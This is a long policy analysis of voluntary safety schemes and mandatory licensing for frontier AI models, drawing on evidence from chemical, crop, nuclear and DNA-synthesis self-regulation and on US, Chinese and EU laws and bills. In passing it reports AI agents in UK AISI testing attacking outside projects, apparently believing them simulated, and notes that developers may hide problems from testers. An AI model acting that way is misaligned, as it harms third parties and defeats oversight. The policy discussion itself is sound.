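The companies that later joined were already cutting their releases three times as fast as the rest. After 1990 their yearly rate of reduction rose by 3.8 percentage points, while the non-participants' rate rose by 4.9. Comparing these changes instead of the totals, a simple correction for selection bias called difference-in-differences, shows no benefit from joining. The correction is rough, because it relies on two years of earlier data and participants may already have made their easiest cuts. The EPA also invited thousands of companies that never joined, and some may have reduced their releases in response.

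The programme looks more effective in another comparison. Before it began, releases of the 17 chemicals were falling about as fast as releases of other chemicals on the register. From 1990 to 1995 they fell by 47%, against 25% for the others. However, an international treaty was phasing out some of the 17 because they damage the ozone layer, and the federal government was introducing new rules on hazardous air pollutants at about the same time. The EPA notes that releases of the targeted chemicals not covered by the treaty also fell by half between 1988 and 1995.

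Later studies disagree about how much the programme achieved. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had joined. Plants that had made their own commitments did not cut their releases more than similar plants that had not. This method removes many differences between companies, but it can't show whether joining changed a company as a whole, because a company could keep its pledge by making cuts at plants that had never signed. Vidovic and Khanna also report that an earlier study, which included the plants of companies that stayed out, found that participating plants did cut more.

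The programme may also have offered a reward that the EPA did not advertise, which was lighter scrutiny from regulators. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that participants received it, that companies joined partly because they expected it, and that pollution fell as a result. If so, the programme's effect depended on the government's power to inspect and fine companies, though the programme itself had no penalties.

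### Responsible Care

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

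The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. For example, it required companies to keep reducing waste, but a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that ignored the code, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the first major test of the programme.

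King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because that estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the study. Their results are good evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the same period, so someone who studied only members could easily have judged the programme a success.

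*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used a stronger correction for selection bias. It relied on instrumental variables, which here are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no other effect on the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, but the pressure would not directly change pollution in Louisiana. This lets researchers separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to comparable plants.

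This method would be biased if Dow took cleaner equipment developed for New Jersey and installed it in Louisiana. But the bias would make Responsible Care look more effective than it was, so it can't explain why the study found no benefit.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two researchers, estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at 0.66. Both methods show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain. One likely reason the code did more for safety than for pollution is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions.

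An accident at one company also hurt others in the industry. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this spillover grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry set up a body to regulate itself. The industry could therefore gain from Responsible Care even if its members did not pollute less.

From 2005 the association, which had relied on self-assessment, required outside certification. Accredited auditors visited each company's headquarters and plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compared members' emissions before and after the change with those of other chemical plants. The preliminary draft found no significant effect, and neither did the published version (2019). *The effects of third party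 certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used data from 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

The content of the audits may explain this. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and checking environmental goals, but a company could pass without meeting any particular level of emissions. The auditors AI companies are hiring under the White House accord could face the same limitation, because each company will write its own minimum standards.

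Binding law also came to require most of what the code did. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. A company that only followed the original code in 2002 was therefore mostly obeying the law.

### Genetically engineered crops

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the scheme closest in form to AI testing, in which its scientists review new genetically engineered foods before they go on sale. According to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, a developer can meet officials early to discuss what data they would want. The developer later sends a summary of its own safety assessment, and officials ask, for instance, whether the food contains a new toxin or allergen. If the answers satisfy them, officials write to say that they have no questions and to remind the developer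 that it remains legally responsible for the food's safety. The FDA publishes a list of completed consultations, whereas the US review of AI models is secret and has no such list.

The FDA completed its first consultation in 1994. By January 2001 it had completed about 45 and believed that every engineered food on the American market had been through one. ASTA (2026), the American seed industry's trade association, puts the total at about 200 and says these consultations cover nearly all transgenic varieties sold for food.

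Developers have good reason to take part, because food law already binds them. The FDA can seize unsafe food and seek the prosecution of whoever sold it. A developer that adds a substance experts do not generally recognise as safe needs the agency's approval before selling the food. Consulting the FDA first is an easy way to find out whether officials see a problem.

Even with full participation, the FDA wanted a legal requirement. In *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001), it proposed to make developers notify it at least 120 days before selling a new food, though it did not propose to require approval for all such foods. It was concerned that the technology was changing, and had no new evidence against the foods already on sale. The first 45 consultations covered only nine general kinds of modification, mostly meant to help farmers, such as resistance to insects. The FDA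 expected later products to alter the food itself, and more of them to come from abroad.

As an example of what could go wrong, the FDA also cited a company that had put a Brazil nut gene into soya intended for animal feed. The company's tests showed that people with a Brazil nut allergy also reacted to the soya, and it never sold the product. The FDA wanted to be sure it would hear about such changes before the food reached shops.

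*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that by July 2008 the FDA had still not finalised its rule to make notice mandatory, because it thought voluntary notice was enough. The FDA never had to show whether the requirement would have helped, and consultation remains voluntary today.

A review of the files suggests that some developers took the process less seriously than the participation figures imply. In *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, Gurian-Sherman examined 14 of the first 53 consultations for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group. The FDA had asked for more data in six of them, and in three of those six the developer did not provide it. One developer replied that the extra figures would "not significantly enhance the data set". The FDA could not require the data, so it finished its reviews without them. Gurian-Sherman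 also found obvious errors that the FDA had missed in three files. His sample was small, and his organisation wanted mandatory approval. He accepted that the crops then on sale appeared safe to eat.

ABLE's *US FDA's Senior Officials Express Importance of Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* reprints a later statement that the FDA had completed 184 consultations and that no food safety concerns had emerged afterwards. That is a good record, but it doesn't show how much the consultations contributed. The officials may have prevented harm, or the products may have been safe anyway. Since nearly every product went through the process, researchers have no unscreened group to compare them with.

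Consultation before sale also does not address crops that escape earlier. GAO counted six unauthorised releases between 2000 and 2008 in which engineered crops got into food, animal feed or crops grown for either. It found no evidence of harm to health, though some of the releases cost American farmers export sales. In 2006 the FDA added a separate voluntary check for new proteins in plants still in field trials. There is a similar gap in AI when developers use a powerful model internally before anyone outside has tested it.

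### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They fund INPO, which sends experienced plant staff to inspect each plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses the plants and does its own inspections.

INPO membership is voluntary only in a narrow sense. The NRC requires each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up after an accident. According to Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the NRC, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, a plant that refused INPO's inspectors would soon be unable to meet a condition of its federal licence. He also notes that the federal law on nuclear accidents in effect makes plants insure one another, which gives every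 operator a financial reason to want the others inspected.

INPO can also turn to the regulator. King and Lenox report that it has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. The two bodies still work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's submission under the international nuclear safety treaty.

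INPO's design has strong features, but its effect is hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in industries with few companies, nearly all usually join a scheme at the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Any improvement in American plants since 1979 could have come from INPO, from the NRC's rules, or from operators' fear of another accident.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

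Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order includes part of a dangerous virus and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In 2009 several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen orders and customers. The US government published voluntary guidance the following year. Consortium members make most of the world's synthetic genes, but a supplier that stays out saves the cost of screening and can fill orders faster.

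High participation did not make the screening reliable. In a 2023 test by Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Many suppliers had screening systems, so asking whether a company screens its orders would have given a misleading picture of its defences. This is the only one of the five schemes in which outsiders tested the safeguard by trying to get past it, as AI testers do when they look for jailbreaks.

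The US government has tried to strengthen screening through research funding. A 2024 White House framework directed federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. It did not bind suppliers directly or cover customers who pay with private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and told funding agencies to enforce the new version.

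### Which features went with real effects?

In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues sort earlier studies of voluntary pollution programmes by result. Five found that a programme reduced pollution, five found no benefit, and two found that participants did worse. The count is only a rough guide, because several of the studies examine the same programme and Vidovic and Khanna wrote some of the negative ones. Most of the American evidence also dates from the 1990s. Still, such an even split would be surprising if voluntary programmes generally had large effects.

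| Scheme | Who checks | What a company risks by refusing or failing |
|---|---|---|
| FDA crop consultation | Officials, from the developer's summary | Legal action if the food proves unsafe |
| 33/50 | Nobody, though emissions are public | Lost publicity, perhaps closer inspection |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company itself | Expulsion, a threat the association had not used |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Accredited auditors | Loss of certification and membership |
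| INPO | Staff with experience of running plants | Loss of insurance, or action by the NRC |
| DNA screening | Mostly the supplier itself | Loss of federally funded customers |

The clearest pattern is that almost all companies take part when a regulator has other legal powers it can use against them, as the FDA and the NRC do. The 33/50 programme had no sanctions of its own, and 87% of eligible companies stayed out. This fits the economists' argument that a company accepts a voluntary scheme when refusing could leave it worse off. But near-universal participation does not guarantee safety, as the DNA test showed.

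The evidence for outside inspection is mixed. It made no measurable difference to Responsible Care. But Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also uses outside auditors. In both studies, certified plants cut their pollution more than others did.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties for Responsible Care's failure to reduce pollution. That is plausible, but none of these studies compares the same scheme with and without penalties. Accidents also fell before the association required outside audits, even though no members were expelled. A company's interest in avoiding a particular harm may therefore matter as much as the scheme's design. For AI, this suggests that a voluntary scheme will work best on dangers that would hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and less well on harm that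 falls mainly on others.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could compare 1,523 chemical companies, but only six companies have signed the White House accord, all on the same day. No statistical method can determine a scheme's effect from so few cases. Researchers will have to examine particular episodes, for example to see whether a developer repaired a flaw that testers had found, and rely on records that companies rarely publish.

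AI also lacks an agreed unit of harm. The pollution studies could add up pounds of benzene or lead and weight them by toxicity. An AI model's test results vary with the computing power and instructions it gets, so two honest testers can disagree about whether the model has become more dangerous.

Vidovic and Khanna used data from the Toxics Release Inventory because reporting to it is compulsory, and they cite evidence that companies overstate their greenhouse gas cuts when reporting is voluntary. Without the inventory, the EPA would have had to judge 33/50 largely by what participants chose to report, and nobody could have seen that non-participants were improving too. AI companies, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves which test results to release.

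AI also changes faster than these other industries. A chemical plant usually emits much the same substances from year to year, so researchers could follow it for a decade. The FDA had seen only nine kinds of modification after about seven years of consultations. AI developers replace their best models within months, so a study of AI screening that needed ten years of data would describe models no longer in use.

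Finally, unlike nuclear operators, AI developers do not share one another's losses. If one company's model causes a disaster, its competitors may face new laws and a hostile public, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. But those competitors don't have to pay for the damage, and no insurer can in effect shut them down for refusing an inspection.

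## What would mandatory licensing do differently?

American companies can't sell a new drug or a new type of airliner until a federal agency approves it, and China requires official clearance before a company offers a chatbot to the public. The United States has no such law for AI models. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would require outside testing. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a full licence.

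### The parts of a licence

A licensing law needs a trigger (which products require permission), a standard (what a product must achieve), a burden of proof (who has to show that it does), a deadline, a power to refuse or revoke, and an appeal. American drug and aircraft laws show how these parts work, and each part raises a problem when applied to AI.

| Part | New drug | New airliner design | Problem for AI |
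|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any new drug | Any new design | Whether to count computing power, ability or users |
| Standard | Safe and effective for its stated use | Published airworthiness rules | No agreed measure of "safe enough" |
| Burden of proof | The manufacturer, mainly through clinical trials | The manufacturer, through analysis and tests | Test results are often ambiguous |
| Deadline | Officials usually aim to decide within 6 or 10 months | None for the decision itself | Developers replace models within months |
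| Refusal or revocation | The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse or revoke a certificate | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal court | For a revoked certificate, a safety board and then a court | Some evidence is classified |

With a trigger based on computing power, a developer knows before training starts whether it will need a licence. A trigger based on the model's abilities matches the danger more closely, but somebody has to test the finished model to apply it.

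The standard is the hardest part of licensing to transfer to AI. An airliner with more than 44 seats must be able to empty within 90 seconds with half its exits unusable, and an inspector with a stopwatch can check that. A law could similarly bar any model that breaks into a test network, but officials would have to keep rebuilding the network and still decide how well the model's filters offset its hacking skill.

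The burden of proof decides what happens when evidence is unclear. UK AISI couldn't determine how much GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside projects were due to the model thinking the projects were simulated. That doubt would have counted against release if the law had required OpenAI to prove the model safe, but in OpenAI's favour if officials had to prove it dangerous.

A deadline protects applicants from officials who never decide, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, distrusted the safety evidence for thalidomide, a sedative. From 1960 she kept it off the American market by repeatedly returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress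 required the FDA to explicitly approve any new drug before it could be sold. An AI law that approved models automatically after 45 days would be easier on developers, but it would let through models that overworked testers had never examined.

### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots. The filing is legally just that, but it is in effect a licence, because a provider can't properly launch until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, accepts it.

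1. The provider tests its training data and its model's answers, and writes a security assessment.
2. It submits the assessment to the CAC's provincial office with supporting material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials there check the documents and test the service.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC for a final review.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a number, which the provider must display.

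A company that builds a product on a model already on the list can use a simpler local registration. The CAC counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year, and the total more than doubled during 2025. The CAC does not publish a comparable list of refusals, so the number of filings does not show how strict it is.

Officials mainly judge the content a service produces. A technical document of February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, listed 31 risks in five groups, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. Providers were also told to watch for models that could deceive people,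 copy themselves or help make weapons, but the document set no pass mark for those dangers.

China's experience shows that a government can require prior approval for hundreds of AI services, using numerical standards, without stopping its companies from producing strong models. It is poor evidence that approval prevents cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, because the filing process does not test for either in depth. The Interim Measures also do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research or internal work.

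### Compulsory tests without a veto

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes close to compulsory testing without a veto. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

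The programme would test for weapons risks, loss of control, deception and other dangers, then give the developer a formal report. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to ban a model because of its results. A developer that had cooperated fully could therefore release a model the day after receiving a report that found serious risks.

The bill is less clear about whether a developer can release a model before the tests are over. It sets no deadline for the department to finish testing, and a developer can release a model only while it is meeting its duty to participate. Officials have no power to refuse a release, but they could in practice delay one by repeatedly asking for more material.

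The bill would also require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including "licensing requirements", within 360 days of its becoming law. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, argues that the bill grants no formal power of oversight but amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. This is plausible because officials would have to design the next stage, but Congress would still have to pass it.

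Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a weaker requirement in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would make developers give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers models that perform well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. A new board would work out how to measure that ability.

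After testing, the NSA would issue "voluntary security guidance". The law firm King & Spalding confirms that the bill does not require government approval or any repairs to the model. A developer that withheld access would have a week to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $36.5 million, which a company with billions in revenue might well accept.

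Warner's September bill went further. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call describes binding standards but no permit that a developer must obtain, so the bill falls between compulsory testing and licensing in strength.

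On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Republican Senator Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate has not rejected the bill in a vote, and Warner promised to keep trying.

### Bills that would let officials stop a release

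Senators from both parties had meanwhile been negotiating a broader bill. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that it might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would then bear the burden of proof, but only once the secretary had asked. The negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

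After the November elections, stronger proposals appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Schiff's MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only MONITOR would require approval before every release it covers.

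| Proposal | Who tests | If the tests go badly | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal, 2025 | Energy Department | The developer gets a report | Release may go ahead if the developer has complied |
| Warner, July 2026 | NSA | The developer gets voluntary guidance | Release goes ahead after 21 days |
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | Government can block the model | Release goes ahead |
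| SAFE AI | Government staff inside the company | Commerce secretary can block the model | Release goes ahead if the model meets the standards |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Regulator can refuse approval | The model stays unreleased |

A veto and a licence differ in the last column. Suppose testers find on a Monday that a model can break into hospital networks, and its developer plans to launch on Friday. To veto the launch, an official has to read the report, decide the evidence is good enough and sign an order by Friday. Under a licensing system, the developer can't launch until the official signs an approval. A veto therefore works well only if the regulator is quick and willing to confront a powerful company.

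SAFE would reach further than MONITOR in other ways. Its evaluators would test models before staff used them internally, which addresses the danger that a release licence would not cover. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained ability, and require human oversight of AI research. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait, and developers would probably have released several more generations of models by then.

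None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day it was introduced. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

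### An invented comparison

A simple calculation with invented figures shows the advantages and drawbacks of licensing compared with a voluntary scheme. In this example, developers finish 20 models in a year, 2 of which are dangerous, and the tests catch 70% of dangerous models.

The voluntary scheme examines 80% of models, and developers heed a bad result 75% of the time. On average it stops 2 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.84 dangerous models. The licence covers 95% of models, because a few developers evade it, and the developers it covers always obey. On average it stops 2 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 1.33 dangerous models.

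Both systems also delay the 18 harmless models. Suppose a voluntary review takes 30 days and a licence takes 60. Assume also that the tests wrongly flag 10% of the harmless models, and that a harmless model officials wrongly stop waits another 90 days while its developer gets it cleared.

| | Voluntary scheme | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models stopped | 0.84 | 1.33 |
| Dangerous models released | 1.16 | 0.67 |
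| Harmless models reviewed | 14.4 | 17.1 |
| Harmless models wrongly stopped | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Total delay to harmless models | 529 days | 1,180 days |

The licence stops 0.49 more dangerous models and adds 651 days of delay to harmless ones, or about 1,330 days for each additional dangerous model stopped. That delay would be worthwhile if a dangerous model could shut down hospitals across a country, but not if it could only write slightly better scam emails. Under both systems, officials stop more harmless models than dangerous ones because harmless models are much more common.

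Weak tests limit both the licence and the voluntary scheme. If tests caught only 35% of dangerous models, the licence would stop about 0.67 of the 2, fewer than the voluntary scheme stopped with tests that catch 70%. The delays would stay the same, so each additional dangerous model stopped would require twice as much delay. Even with the 70% tests, a licence that covered every model could stop only 1.4 of the 2.

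Better tests can't fully make up for refusals either. With perfect tests, the voluntary scheme would stop 1.2 dangerous models, still below the licence's 1.33. It would stop more, 1.26, if 95% of models went through it and developers acted on 95% of bad results. The case for a licence therefore weakens as more companies take part in screening and act on its findings.

The calculation assumes that models outside the voluntary scheme are no more dangerous than those inside it. If reckless developers are the most likely to stay out, the calculation makes the voluntary scheme look better than it is. It also leaves out the further benefit from any developers that would make a model safer before applying for a licence, for fear of a refusal. But it may overstate the benefit of licensing by assuming that tests work equally well under both systems. A developer that can lose a launch over a bad test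 result has more reason to hide problems from the testers, although a law could also give testers access that companies now refuse.

### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential paper, argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models can spread quickly through theft or open release. If all three are true, a regulator that waits for harm may be unable to undo the release. The paper proposes safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, of which licensing is the most demanding. It also warns that badly designed rules could slow innovation and favour established companies.

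Later events have supported parts of the argument. UK AISI did not know that some of its agents were attacking outside projects until its network raised an alarm, and a model completed its hardest cyber range much sooner than the institute had expected. These cases show that dangers can surprise competent testers. They also suggest that a licensing authority using the same tests could have approved a model whose worst behaviour nobody had yet seen.

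Current advocates put more weight on companies' incentives. According to Roll Call, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies nearing enormous share sales would regulate themselves if doing so reduced their value. Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, reports that Schatz wants Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that a law must require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it. Such a law would also deal with free-riding.

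Licensing could also be fairer to companies than informal pressure is. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a White House request that came with no published standard, deadline or right of appeal. Under a good licensing law, the company would have known in advance what it had to show, officials would have had a deadline for answering, and a court could have reviewed a refusal.

### The objections and the replies

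Large companies can afford lawyers and long reviews, so a licensing requirement may protect them from newcomers. They may also come to dominate the regulator, which economists call capture. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to Anderljung and colleagues, that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few hands. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI gave such critics some reason for suspicion by asking the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", so even a leading developer doesn't always see licensing as in its interest.

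A high compute threshold addresses the worry about newcomers fairly well. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. If a rented chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs $111 million, which is more than most start-ups spend. But as chips get cheaper, more developers will cross a fixed threshold, and under the bill Congress would have to approve any new definition.

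A high trigger does not reduce companies' influence over officials. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out much of its certification work, and it approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. The usual remedies are published reasons for decisions, limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies, and independent testers, which reduce the danger but don't remove it. Voluntary screening is also open to such influence, since the largest developers saw a draft of the review framework.

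Governments also lack the staff to review models, and if every model needed a licence, that shortage would delay every launch. CAISI, with $10 million a year, could hardly examine each new model thoroughly within weeks. Congress faced a similar problem with drugs, and since 1992 it has let the FDA charge manufacturers fees to hire more reviewers and speed up decisions. Frontier developers could easily afford such fees, but an agency that depends on them may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

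MONITOR and FRONTIER would instead have independent organisations do the testing. A separate bipartisan draft would have CAISI license private auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Some in the industry already object to the draft's auditing regime as "aggressive". Private testers would ease the shortage, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit.

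Political misuse is a more serious objection, because an official who can withhold permission can ask for favours in return for granting it. China openly makes political content part of its standard. An American administration could do the same covertly, for example by repeatedly finding technical faults in a model that criticised the president. Cruz said Warner's September bill would give the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

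Supporters can answer that officials already have this power in a less accountable form, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Whether licensing would be an improvement depends on how the law is worded. A narrow standard, written reasons and quick access to a judge would leave less room for abuse than a private phone call does. But a broad standard such as "serious risk to national economic security" would make abuse easier, because officials could block a model by not deciding.

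A national licence would only partly cover open-weight and foreign models. It could still bind American companies that host or sell a Chinese model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts an open-source release as a deployment and bans anyone from deploying a covered system in American commerce unless they take part in the testing programme. That would keep untested foreign models out of legitimate products, but it would do little to stop a criminal from downloading one and running it on his own computers. Exempting American open-weight developers, as the voluntary review reportedly does, would leave even more models outside the licence.

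Opponents also fear losing time to China. When Cruz objected to Warner's bill, he described AI as an economic and ideological race, and said that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, and the bill's 45 days would be a meaningful share of that gap. But a review before release doesn't stop a developer from training its next model, so the country's technical lead need not shrink by 45 days. The delay would mostly affect American customers and network defenders, who would get each new model later.

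Chinese companies also need clearance before they launch public services at home, so American companies that needed a licence would not be competing with unregulated Chinese ones. However, China's filing requirement covers a different danger and doesn't restrict research inside a company. An American law that also controlled internal use, as SAFE would, could slow the research itself, which makes the concern about lost time much stronger.

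## How can voluntary screening and binding rules be combined?

A government can make some of a developer's duties binding and leave others voluntary. The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that do this, and American legislators and analysts have proposed more such laws. These laws and proposals differ mainly in what happens when a company declines a test or ignores the result.

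### A voluntary code as proof of compliance

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act contains little detail on how to do this, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides a method.

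A developer that signs the code's chapter on safety and security writes a safety framework, tests each new model against it, and reports the results to the AI Office, generally before release. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators of its own choosing, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. An American developer can decline outside evaluation, but for a signatory in Europe it is the normal way to meet a legal duty.

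In return, the European Commission promised signatories more predictability and less paperwork, because it would focus on whether they were following the code. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by the time the duties began. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No large Chinese developer signed, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

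Meta refused to sign the code, but it has the same legal duties as a signatory and must show the AI Office that it meets them by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A large company with its own lawyers can manage this, so the pressure to sign is modest.

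The code's main weakness is that each signatory sets its own limits on acceptable risk. The AI Office can dispute those limits, but it needs enough skilled staff to do so. Outsiders can't easily judge the limits, because a signatory must give its full framework to the office but may publish only a summary. Mistral, for example, signed the code but had published no framework by June 2026, though this doesn't show that it broke the code.

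The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, when its AI Office had already been holding technical talks with developers for a year. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission learns of the model during training, whereas an American developer decides for itself whether to ask for a review.

The office has also gained sources of evidence that the companies don't control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers, a complaints form, and a channel for businesses that build on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model.

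### Compulsory disclosure with voluntary testing

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lets companies choose their tests but requires them to tell the public what they did. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators can report that.

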